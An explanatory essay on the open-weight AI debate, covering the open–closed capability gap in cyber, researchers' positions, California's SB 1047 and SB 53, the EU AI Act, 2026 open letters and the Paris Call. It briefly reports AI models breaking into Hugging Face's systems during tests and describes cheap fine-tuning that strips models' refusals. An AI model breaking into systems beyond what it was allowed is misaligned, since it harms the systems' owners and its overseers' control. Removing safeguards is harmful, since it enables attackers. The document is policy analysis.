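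One ranking can exaggerate how close the race is. In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi judged Kimi K3 a good model that did better on benchmarks than it would in practice, and found it exactly on the trend set by earlier Chinese models. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the gap between open and closed models more carefully for hacking. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance* adds that the open models cost much less to run, and that AISI warned defenders would have less time to prepare.

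The shorter gap reduces how long a company can delay a danger by withholding its weights. Suppose an American laboratory trains a model that can break into ordinary company networks, and keeps it private. If the gap holds, somebody else will post the weights of a similarly capable model four to seven months later. That delay is worth something, but it does not prevent the danger.

Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the general public in April 2026. By the same arithmetic, downloadable models would match its hacking ability between August and November of that year. But Epoch AI estimated that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend, so downloadable models might take until June 2027 to match it.

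Shevlane and Dafoe advise asking what the whole field should do. That advice was easier to follow when the field consisted of a few American and British laboratories whose staff knew one another. Following it now would also require persuading Chinese companies with good business reasons to publish.

*Has the AI race shifted* (Shao and Graylin, 2026) explains why Chinese laboratories release their weights. American export controls kept the best chips from them, so they designed models that need less computing. Publishing the weights brings them help from researchers around the world and lets foreign cloud companies supply much of the hardware for running the models. Moonshot, for example, had to stop accepting new subscribers three days after it launched K3 because it did not have enough computers (Scientific American, *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*). A laboratory can also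 give away its weights and still charge customers who would rather not run the model themselves.

American critics offer another explanation for the low prices. They say Chinese laboratories train their models on the answers of closed American ones, a method known as distillation. Shao and Graylin reject this as the main cause. If the critics are right, the case for keeping weights secret is weaker, because a company that sells hosted access passes on some of its model's ability to rivals even if it never releases the weights.

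Not everyone can run the largest models, even when their weights are open. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even compressed to half a byte each, they would fill 1.4 terabytes, and just holding them would take 18 powerful chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. A criminal gang can rent such chips, but the rental company can ask who its customers are. Cloud companies therefore keep some of the control that developers of the largest models give up when they release the weights. They have less control over smaller models such as DeepSeek's V4 Flash, which runs on cheaper hardware. Shao and Graylin place V4 Flash one point behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna on a general index of ability.

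China's government may not stay content with this either. In a speech in Shanghai the day after K3's launch, President Xi Jinping urged his audience to encourage open source and also called for laws, monitoring and emergency systems to keep AI secure. Shao and Graylin think the risk of misuse gives the United States and China a common interest in agreeing on safety tests. An agreement would restore some of the scarcity that Hinton's argument depended on, but only for models not yet released.

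### Hinton, Li and Ng in Las Vegas

Hinton, Ng and Fei-Fei Li discussed this question on stage at the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas on 5 August 2026. Buntz (2026) reports in *Where AI pioneers Hinton, Li and Ng converge and diverge* that Ng accused leading laboratories of spreading fear to "drive laws that crack down on open-weight models". Ng said the companies that had warned of human extinction and mass unemployment were now lobbying to keep AI closed.

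Hinton trusted companies no more than Ng did, but he reached the opposite conclusion about regulation. He said that every industry would like to avoid regulation, and that the AI industry had spent a lot of money persuading people that it works like a car's brakes, whereas he compared it to the steering wheel.

He said he had opposed open weights because they make it easier for people to train models for purposes such as cyberattacks, but that this fight was lost. The cost of training no longer keeps most people from having a large model of their own. Two and a half years earlier, he had wanted regulators to keep such models closed.

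His concession is convincing for models at the level of K3 or GLM-5.2, because the weights are already on too many machines to be withdrawn. It does not show that withholding the weights of unreleased models is futile. If a future model could guide an untrained person through making a pathogen, its developer's decision about whether to release the weights would still matter a great deal.

Li refused to choose between open and closed, calling the choice artificial. She pointed to nuclear physics, where scientists publish their papers freely while governments strictly control uranium. This is a sensible model for AI if people can agree on what corresponds to the uranium. Weights resemble uranium in that they are the ready-to-use product of an expensive process. But weights are information that anyone can copy for almost nothing, whereas inspectors can weigh uranium and notice when some is missing.

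Advanced chips are a better match, since few companies make them and they can't be sent over the internet. Bengio has proposed building controls into the chips so that they would run only code approved by an agreed authority. He warned that developers would also need to secure their weights, because using or fine-tuning a finished model is cheap and does not need the best chips.

The three also disagreed about how soon AI will surpass people. The Current's *AI pioneers are split on the technology’s risk to jobs* reports that Hinton expected AI to be smarter than people at everything within "the next few to 20 years", and "probably less". Ng said people know far more about their own lives and businesses than AI does, and saw no plausible way for it to close that gap for many decades. If Ng is right, restricting weights now would have large downsides and prevent little harm. Li's call for "science,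 not science fiction" was more a complaint about the tone of the debate than a forecast. According to Cadena 3, all three accepted that AI needs some regulation.

### Positions in between

Bengio is further from wanting a general ban than his virus comparison suggests. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2025), which he co-wrote, identifies 16 problems that researchers would need to solve to manage the risks of open models. The summary on his profile at the research group FAR.AI, *Yoshua Bengio*, describes unique advantages of open-weight models and calls for openness about methods and tests as well as weights. There are differences on LeCun's side too. James Landay of Stanford thinks releasing weights alone is not enough for science.

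*Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues that people often treat openness as a goal in itself, even when nobody has shown that the conditions for it are safe. It proposes a tiered approach, in which whether to release the weights depends on the model. In an article that the magazine Transformer also published, CFG observes that each developer now decides alone, without any shared standard, and recommends stricter conditions for more capable models.

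Suppose the maker of Heron, the hypothetical model that takes medical notes in Swahili, trains a successor that is also very good at breaking into hospital record systems. The maker could respond in several ways.

The company could delay release by offering hosted access at first, giving hospitals a year to repair their systems, and then posting the weights. Seger and colleagues expected some dangerous models to become safe to release in this way, as society became more resilient. A delay helps only if the defenders use it, and Papadatos's hospital may not. It helps even less against a danger that has no fix, such as a new pathogen.

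The company could set a limit on capability, keep the new model private and release a weaker one that still writes good Swahili. OpenAI did something similar with gpt-oss, an open-weight model. It postponed the release in July 2025 to run more safety tests. Before releasing the model in August, it fine-tuned a copy to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, to see what a malicious user could achieve. Seger and colleagues had asked for this kind of test.

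A developer also has to decide what to compare the result with. One option is the models people can already download, but small increases in danger can then add up. If ten developers in turn each release a model 10 per cent more dangerous than the last, the danger grows to about 2.6 times its original level. A fixed limit avoids this, but once a Chinese model has exceeded the limit, an American company that respects it loses customers without making anyone much safer.

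Bengio prefers to give trustworthy researchers access to the code of the strongest systems, with technical measures to stop them from taking it away. This would provide much of the outside scrutiny that open weights allow, but it wouldn't help the doctor in Nairobi, who is not a safety researcher and wants a model that nobody can switch off. Transformer describes a possible future in which only verified users can get some models' weights. These users could include hospitals, though a single leak would end the restriction. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first Llama model only to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them publicly.

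Scott Alexander, who attacked OpenAI's plans for openness in 2015, now thinks it is best to wait. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026), he explains that he had expected AI to depend on clever algorithms, so that anyone who obtained one could become a leading laboratory. It depended instead on computing power, and people who download a model can use it but cannot improve it much. Closed models have also stayed about six months ahead of open ones, which would give their developers some warning of a dangerous ability before it became public.

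He calls himself neutral. He expects open weights to prove unsustainable but does not want to ban them yet. He sees value in people owning their AI instead of using it on a company's terms. He thinks governments react strongly to small disasters and hardly at all to predictions. He argues that AI will make bioterrorism twice as effective before it makes it a thousand times more effective, and he expects the first AI-assisted attack that kills two people to bring on a ban. He does not apply this reasoning to an AI takeover, because he thinks a superintelligence would give no warning until it was ready.

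Alexander admits that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI progress so fast, that the small attack might not come in time to serve as a warning. If serious attempts happen once every five years on average, and models go from doubling an attack's effect to multiplying it a thousandfold in two years, there is about a 67 per cent chance of no attempt in those two years. He thinks AI would probably make attempts more frequent, which would improve the odds of a warning, and that hacking would alarm governments anyway.

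A ban after the first attack also could not recall the weights the attacker had used. It could only prevent the release of stronger ones. Alexander's plan therefore works only if the world can live permanently with the first model that causes a public disaster.

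## How did the researchers' disputes enter public debate and law?

Scott Alexander expects governments to wait for a small disaster before they restrict open weights. Since 2023, researchers have pushed governments to act sooner on AI in general, while their opponents have tried to prevent premature action. Both sides have used open letters, testimony and direct lobbying, though it is often unclear which of these had any effect.

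### Petitions and hearings in 2023

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on dangerous technologies, published an open letter. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. The letter collected 31,810 signatures, including those of Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Elon Musk. Kahn (2023) also names Emad Mostaque as a signer. His company, Stability AI, had published the weights of its image generator, so supporting a pause did not necessarily mean supporting closed models.

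Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng argued against the pause in an online discussion that April. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in Time that he had refused to sign the letter because it asked for too little, and he called for an indefinite worldwide halt.

No leading laboratory announced a pause. Sam Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not do so for some time, but he was correcting a claim in an early draft of the letter. He thought the letter lacked technical detail, and he did not say that it had affected OpenAI's plans.

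In May the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio, Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei signed it. *Statement on AI Extinction*, a forum post announcing it, noted that executives from Microsoft and Google had signed, but none from Meta. The heads of competing laboratories could sign the statement without changing what they did because it called for no particular measure.

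The Center said in its *Statement on AI Risk* that it wanted to show how many experts took the most severe risks seriously, and it succeeded. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the statement to the European Parliament in September. But the Commission had proposed the EU's AI Act in 2021, and the Parliament's committees had voted to add rules for general-purpose models before the statement appeared, so it could not have prompted either step.

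The researchers took their disagreement to the United States Senate. Altman told a subcommittee in May 2023 that he wanted an agency to license the most capable models. Amodei, Bengio and Russell testified to the same subcommittee in July, and LeCun defended open release before the intelligence committee in September. That month Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the senators who led the subcommittee, proposed a licensing body, which some of their witnesses had supported. Congress did not create it.

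LeCun, Ng and Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, were among more than 1,800 people who signed the *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, which Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, published on 31 October. They accepted that open models carry risks but said proprietary ones do too. They asked governments to support open as well as closed development, and warned that rushing into the wrong regulation could concentrate power in a few companies.

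President Biden had ordered the Commerce Department to study models with widely available weights the day before the statement, so the statement did not cause the study. In July 2024 the department advised the government to monitor open weights instead of restricting them, which was close to what the signers wanted. It had consulted hundreds of people and organisations, including Mozilla. They may have influenced the advice, but its similarity to the signers' position does not show that they did.

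### SB 1047

California came closest to turning the argument into a strict law. In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047. The final version covered models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Training Meta's largest model that summer, Llama 3.1, had taken about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, or 38 per cent of the threshold, so the bill would have applied mostly to future models.

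The developer of such a model would have had to:

- write a safety plan before training, and later hire an outside auditor every year;
- protect the model against theft and be able to shut it down;
- test whether it could cause "critical harm", and not release it if the risk was unreasonable;
- report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours.

Critical harm included mass casualties from a biological weapon and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused at least $500 million of damage. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. This partly met LeCun's objection that language models only repeat what is in libraries, because developers would not have been responsible for a model that did only that.

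The rules for modified models were harder to settle. Early drafts appeared to require developers to be able to shut down copies that other people had downloaded, which is impossible. Wiener narrowed the requirement to models the developer still controlled. But developers also had to take reasonable care that modified copies did not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

The bill treats a fine-tuned version of a covered model as a new model only if the fine-tuning costs more than $10 million and uses at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations. Suppose a company spends $200 million training a covered model and posts the weights. If a hobbyist spends $500 on fine-tuning that removes the model's refusals, the company's duty of care extends to the hobbyist's copy. If a rival instead spends $15 million on fine-tuning and uses at least that much computing, the rival takes over the developer's duties.

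Fei-Fei Li objected to the bill in Fortune in August 2024, arguing that developers cannot predict every use of their models and would protect themselves by releasing less. The bill would rarely have applied to universities directly, because they could not train models large enough to be covered, but they relied on weights that companies gave away. Ng argued that governments should regulate applications, not the underlying technology. He wrote that an electric motor can go into a blender or a guided bomb, and nobody holds the motor's maker responsible for the bomb. LeCun thought that making developers liable for what others did with open models would stop companies from releasing them.

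Hinton, Bengio and Russell, writing with the law professor Lawrence Lessig, called the bill the "bare minimum" for effective regulation and light-touch given the size of the danger. The large companies had already promised to test their models for such risks, so the bill would mostly have made them keep that promise. Bengio replied to Li in Fortune that the shutdown rule no longer applied to copies of a model outside its developer's control.

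That answers Li's objection about shutdowns but not her objection about the duty of care. Supporters can argue that removing safeguards is so cheap and common that a developer should expect it and test for it, as Elizabeth Seger and colleagues had recommended. If the test showed that a $500 modification made the model dangerous, the company would have had to keep the weights private. The two sides therefore disagreed about the bill's intended effect, and better drafting could not have satisfied both. Ng's comparison is imperfect because a motor does the same ordinary job in a bomb as in a blender, whereas a model might supply expertise that an attacker lacks.

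The companies' influence on the bill's text is easier to see than the professors'. In July Anthropic sent the legislature a list of changes it wanted. In August Wiener dropped a proposed state agency and limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had happened. He acknowledged Anthropic's part in the amendments. Amodei then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI opposed the bill and said regulation should come from the federal government, while Musk supported it.

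The legislature passed the bill, but Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He wrote that because the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, it could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. The second objection resembles Ng's, while the first could justify regulating more models instead of fewer. Neither was Li's argument about open weights. Li certainly influenced the opposition, since Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House of Representatives, had cited her when opposing the bill, but it is less certain that Li changed Newsom's mind.

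### What California enacted in 2025

When Newsom announced his veto of SB 1047, he said that Li, who had opposed the bill, and other experts would help the state design better rules. She co-led the group, whose June 2025 report recommended that developers disclose more, that the state protect whistleblowers and that companies report dangerous incidents. Wiener amended his next bill, SB 53, to follow the report, and Newsom credited the report when he signed the bill on 29 September, exactly a year after the veto.

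Under SB 53, large developers publish a safety framework and explain how they apply it. They do not need permission to release a model.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest duties apply to | Models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations with revenue above $500 million | Models presumed to pose systemic risk, normally above 10²⁵ operations |
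| Main duty | Prevent unreasonable risk of critical harm | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Test the model and reduce systemic risks |
| Modified open models | Original developer had a duty of care unless the modification was very large | No separate duty of care for other people's modified copies | Someone who makes a very large modification takes on duties for it |
| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Report without undue delay |

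### How the EU treats open models

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. They require developers to keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

A developer who releases a model openly does not have to meet the first two requirements, because the public can already examine the model, but must still provide the copyright policy and the summary of training data. To qualify, the developer must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model. The Commission's guidelines exclude licences that forbid commercial use or limit the number of users. Meta's Llama licence required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask permission,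 so Llama would not qualify.

The exemption also ends when a model poses systemic risk, which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Llama 3.1 used nearly four times that amount, so its maker would have had no duties under SB 1047 but would face the EU's strictest ones. Under the guidelines, someone who modifies a model normally becomes responsible for the changes only if they use more than a third of the original's training compute. For a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, that is about 3.3 × 10²⁵, close to California's figure.

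Bengio chaired one of the working groups that drafted the EU's code of practice, which turned these duties into practical instructions. Companies can sign the code to show that they comply with the Act, but Meta declined. Bengio's formal role documents his influence on the code, but there is no comparable evidence in the Act of influence from the 2023 letters he signed.

### From a ban on superintelligence to the letters of July 2026

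In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute issued a broader demand, the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed, as did the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. The heads of the leading laboratories did not sign. No legislature had enacted the ban by the end of the year.

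By the summer of 2026, US policymakers were weighing new restrictions on AI. After Moonshot launched Kimi K3, *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) described a possible American ban on Chinese open-weight models. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face's systems during a test. Lawmakers responded with a bill requiring a "kill switch" for AI models, and the administration was considering sanctions on Chinese developers, according to *Nvidia, Microsoft and other tech giants back open-source AI models* (AsiaOne, 2026).

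On 24 July Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, posted an open letter that also appeared as Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signers asked for more computing power for start-ups and researchers, investment in shared datasets and testing tools, and no "premature restrictions on open models". They conceded that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They defended distillation as a normal technique and called for narrow legal remedies for its unlawful use.

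*Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* (Constantin, 2026) counted 25 signers at launch. OpenAI and Google joined over the following weekend, and Microsoft eventually closed the list at more than 270. That left Anthropic as the only frontier laboratory that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

In a post that Anthropic published on 27 July, Amodei said the company had never advocated a ban on open weights, and he called models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would not stop criminals from using them. He wanted tighter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He doubted that wide access would help defenders more than attackers, particularly in biology, where a defence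 might take years to deliver.

He does not propose a ban, but his position is further from the letter's than that suggests. If regulators test an open model with the modifications an attacker could make, and block its release when it fails, some models could be available only through hosted access. SB 1047 would have had the same effect.

The next day, staff at competing laboratories published *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research, in case a slowdown became necessary, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, lists Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signers, and Willison adds Ilya Sutskever. The 2023 signers had wanted a pause without a way to check that everybody was observing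 it, whereas these company employees wanted to build the means of checking first.

Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reported that these documents were meant to influence a voluntary federal process for reviewing new models, which was almost ready. The government had already used export controls in June to force Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks, and had then delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6, as Nolan recounts. Federal review therefore began before the July letters, though they could still shape its details.

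In explaining their positions, lawmakers have given some weight to the petition and a great deal to the incidents. On 4 August Josh Gottheimer, a congressman from New Jersey, endorsed the staff's request. In his office's statement, *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026), he cited both the warnings of people building AI and the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. A month later the sponsors of three state laws on frontier AI called similar incidents a "warning shot" in the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026).

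### The Paris Call

Governments outside the United States also sought common rules. On 21 September, leaders from more than twenty countries called for stronger human oversight of the most advanced systems, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*. France did not sign. Instead, President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting on 9 November that produced the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026).

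France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain signed the Paris Call, along with ten companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and Hugging Face. Bengio took part in the discussions, and his laboratory, LawZero, supported the declaration. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that the American treasury secretary took part, but that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

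The signers promised a common way of testing frontier models and a public collection of the results that are safe to publish. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) lists further commitments. Developers would disclose known risks, admit qualified independent evaluators and set up ways to shut their models down. Governments would open confidential channels for whistleblowers and clarify who is liable for large-scale harm.

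The Paris Call's promise to set up shutdowns cannot cover downloaded copies of Mistral's models. Wiener had to rewrite SB 1047 because of the same problem, but the Call can leave it unsolved because it has no legal force. The French safety group CeSIA criticised the Call as weak. It promises outside testing only "where appropriate" and sets no deadlines or shared limits on risk. Still, companies that had disagreed about open weights in July were able to agree on disclosure. California had similarly found disclosure easier to enact than liability.

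### The quarrel of November 2026

Later that month, company leaders argued over whether people should ever let superintelligent AI make decisions for them. Mills (2026) reported the dispute for Axios on 25 November in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*. According to Yeni Şafak's summary of the report, *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI*, some employees close to Amodei were said to believe that humanity would and should hand over authority safely instead of fighting to keep it. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, had rejected handing control of society to AI, and Altman had called for people to keep authority over their future, though neither named Anthropic.

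Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will. *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* (NDTV Profit) reproduces much of his post, in which he compared government by AI to autocracy and argued that people should not give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency, even if an autocrat made better decisions. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that he also accused rival leaders of "vibes-based" positioning. Mustafa Suleyman, the DeepMind co-founder who now runs Microsoft's AI division, sided with him, according to *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026).

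Axios stood by its report. The report and the denial can both be true, because the anonymous sources described what some employees believe and Amodei described what he believes. His published calls for democratic control of AI are better evidence of his position than the sources' impressions of his staff.

Amodei also distinguished governing a society from doing a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, observes that the industry is finding it harder to keep the two apart. A minister who lets an AI draft one budget has delegated a task, but if every ministry relies on AI for its budgets and officials can no longer check them, ministers may have little say in the laws they still sign.

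## Do the researchers' positions follow their own interests?

On 22 November 2026, three days before the Axios report, Yann LeCun accused Amodei more harshly, writing that since GPT-2 Amodei had been hyping AI's dangers "so that open models would be made illegal and he would stay in control". NDTV's *AI Godfather Calls Dario Amodei's Mindset 'Medieval', Questions OpenAI exit* reproduces the post. According to DailyAI, LeCun had accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei in October 2023 of "massive corporate lobbying" to bring about regulatory capture, in which an industry gets rules that suit it.

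People also accuse companies that give models away of acting in their own interest. The Star's *Mark Zuckerberg, AI's 'open source' evangelist* (2024) reports that sceptics said Meta favoured openness because it had come late to AI and wanted to break up the market with a free model.

Both charges are plausible because a lot of money is at stake. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) cites two studies which found that open-weight models cost customers 70 to 90 per cent less than equally capable closed ones. A company that sells hosted access would therefore gain from restrictions on open models, while a company that earns its money from advertising can afford to give a model away.

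If researchers' views follow their interests, those views should change when the researchers change employers or when their company moves ahead of or falls behind its competitors. The fact that a researcher agrees with their employer is weak evidence by itself, because someone who values openness will tend to choose an open laboratory.

### LeCun, Hinton and Amodei

LeCun defended openness before he had any connection with Facebook. In *A New Publishing Model in Computer Science*, he proposed that researchers post papers in an open repository and review them in public, so that ideas would spread faster. IESE's *The Open-Source AI Debate Pits Tech Leaders Against Each Other* reports that in 2023, while working for Meta, he told the Senate that AI had progressed so fast because researchers freely shared papers, code and trained models.

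LeCun left Meta after twelve years, as its commercial priorities moved away from open research. He still considers open source essential at his new company, AMI Labs, according to Built In's *Yann LeCun Thinks We're Building AI All Wrong*. In June 2026 he attacked the American government for stopping foreigners from using Fable and Mythos, as Kitson (2026) reports in *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans*. Those models belong to Anthropic, so he was defending public access to the products of a closed laboratory he often criticises.

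His record is good evidence that his belief in openness did not come from Meta. It is weaker evidence that his support for releasing model weights was independent of the company, since his early proposal concerned papers, and he began defending the release of large models while Meta was releasing them. He also still has ties to Meta, which is a partner in his new venture, according to The Decoder.

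Geoffrey Hinton left Google so that he could speak freely about AI's dangers. His job had limited what he felt able to say, but it may not have changed what he believed. If people who still work at a laboratory are silent, that is therefore poor evidence that they are not worried.

Hinton had no AI company of his own to protect when he later asked regulators to keep large models closed. In 2023, LeCun complained that warnings from Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell gave corporate lobbyists ammunition, according to The Decoder. That could be true even if all three were sincere.

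Amodei worried about releasing weights before Anthropic existed. In February 2019, he helped write OpenAI's announcement that it was withholding the full GPT-2 model. OpenAI was then still a nonprofit with nothing to sell, but a month later it announced that it would take investors' money, and he may already have known of this plan.

Amodei's later statements do not fit LeCun's claim that he has always wanted open models made illegal. In July 2023 he told senators that a developer loses all control over a model after releasing it openly, but he also said that open-source AI was beneficial in most scientific fields and that the open models of the time posed fairly limited risks. In the post Anthropic published in July 2026, he opposed banning American businesses from using Chinese open models and pointed out that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition. A milder version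 of the charge still holds, because he also wants a crackdown on large-scale distillation, which would make it harder for rivals to produce cheap models.

Anthropic's warnings may also have cost it money. The Financial Times counted words in the company's and Amodei's public statements in 2026 and found that 5 in every 1,000 concerned risk, regulation or restrictions, compared with 0.6 for OpenAI and Altman. Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026) reports the analysis and critics' view that such talk helped bring about the restrictions on Fable and Mythos. Anthropic presumably did not foresee the restrictions, so the episode does not prove that it was willing to lose money for its principles.

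Selling closed models does not determine a company's position on open weights. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all depend on closed models, as Axios observed, but only Anthropic declined to sign the July 2026 letter supporting open weights.

### Musk and xAI

In 2020, three years before he started the competing company xAI, Elon Musk complained that OpenAI's exclusive licence to Microsoft was the opposite of open. By the time he sued OpenAI in 2024, he was running xAI for profit.

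xAI has published the weights of some older Grok models but keeps its newest ones closed. Björkegren counts every xAI release in his sample as closed. Musk can reply that xAI never asked donors for money on the promise of openness, whereas he says OpenAI did. That is a fair answer to the charge of hypocrisy in the lawsuit. But his own company's practice suggests that he does not think a leading laboratory has to be open to be safe, or that he is unwilling to pay the price.

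### Meta's changes of policy

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has changed his public position more than any of the researchers.

| Date | What Zuckerberg or Meta said or did | Meta's situation |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Published a letter, "Open Source AI is the Path Forward" | Had no large cloud business through which to sell AI |
| April 2025 | Said the goal was to build the leading AI and "open source it" | Was launching Llama 4 |
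| July 2025 | Said Meta must be "careful about what we choose to open source" | Was building a new laboratory to compete at the frontier |
| August 2026 | Released Muse Glimmer, a group of small open-weight models, and promised more | Its best model trailed those of OpenAI and Anthropic |
| October 2026 | Released the weights of Muse Spark, a much larger model | Was offering Muse Spark as a cheaper alternative |

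In 2024 Zuckerberg was frank about his commercial reasons. He complained that Apple taxed developers and blocked features on the iPhone, and he did not want to depend on another company's closed system again. NZ Herald's *Meta releases open source AI model* explains that Meta hoped for the kind of influence Google has over mobile phones through Android.

The change in 2025 came less than four months after Zuckerberg told Instagram users that Meta would open-source the world's leading AI. His stated reason, in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, was that superintelligence would raise new dangers. Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*, read this as a sign that Meta might release less. Over the following year, the company put more effort into models it could keep private and charge for, according to Jewish World Review.

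In August 2026 Zuckerberg wrote in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* that people would be able to use superintelligence within a few years. If the dangers of superintelligence had been Meta's main reason for caution in 2025, Meta should have become more cautious as superintelligence got closer, but it released more. Meta's market position explains the timing better. Oman Observer's *Meta unveils an open version of its most powerful AI model* reports that Muse Spark did worse than the leading models at coding, reasoning and writing. Nolan's *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (2026) suggests that Meta was trying to regain momentum.

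Zuckerberg himself says Meta could resume open releases because its new laboratory was up and running. He had not promised in 2025 to stop them, and in 2026 he promised only "some". He also gave Meta's independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for releases, so he can argue that he is still being careful. He opposed restrictions on foreign open models, although those models compete directly with Meta's.

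His main argument is about the balance of power. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, he wrote, that person could win in court even when in the wrong, but if everyone had one, the courts would become fairer. He concluded that superintelligence should go to everybody.

However, much of this distribution would happen through Meta's own services. Meta would offer free versions and sell extra computing power by auction. Zuckerberg says the auction would direct computing power to whatever people find most valuable, but an auction measures value by what people can pay. If a bank bids $50 for an hour of computing and a student bids $2, the bank gets it, even if the student needs it more. Someone who has downloaded Muse Spark does not have to bid, but does need the hardware to run it. CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks* says the model can run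 on two high-end Apple desktop computers.

### Altman's email of 1 October 2022

OpenAI also returned to open weights as it faced growing competition. In April 2025 it was planning its first open language model since GPT-2, as Llama, Mistral's models and DeepSeek became more popular, according to PYMNTS's *Meta Adds ‘Multimodal’ Models to Its Llama AI Stable*. OpenAI released gpt-oss that August.

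Altman made a commercial case for giving away a model in a 2022 email to OpenAI's board, which became an exhibit in the Musk trial. He wanted to release one of roughly GPT-3's ability soon, "before Stability or someone else does", because he expected this to discourage rivals from releasing their own and leave new projects short of money (email reproduced in Willison, 2026).

A start-up might ask investors for $10 million to train a model as good as GPT-3 and sell access to it. If OpenAI then gave away an equally good model, the start-up would have nothing to sell. OpenAI would lose little, because GPT-3 was already two years old and OpenAI could keep selling something better.

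The email is good evidence of Altman's reasoning because he wrote it privately, long before the lawsuit. It may not give all his reasons, since he mentioned "extensive discussions" the board had already had. It also records only a proposal, and OpenAI did not release a language model's weights for nearly three more years.

Open release may only partly achieve what its defenders hope. LeCun wants open weights so that people can choose among many independent AI systems. Altman expected a free model from a leading company to reduce the number of organisations building their own. Both could be right, since users might adapt one free model in thousands of ways while fewer organisations train new ones from scratch. The public would then gain something from the release but still depend on the company for the next model.

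### Open releases and bond yields

If open and closed models have different economic effects, investors might react differently to their release. Björkegren looked for such a difference in the yields of American government bonds. A yield is the annual return a buyer gets by holding a bond, and it depends partly on what investors expect from growth and inflation. He followed yields from 15 trading days before to 15 days after each of 47 model releases between late 2022 and 2025, of which 23 were open-weight and 24 closed.

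After closed releases, yields on 30-year bonds fell by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points relative to their trend. After open releases, they rose by 0.11 to 0.15 points. On a loan of $1 billion, a rise of 0.15 points would add $1.5 million a year in interest. The difference between the two kinds of release was statistically significant, but the evidence for the rise after open releases was weaker. When Björkegren combined all 47 releases, the effect was close to zero. Neither the models' performance nor the open models' countries of origin explained the pattern.

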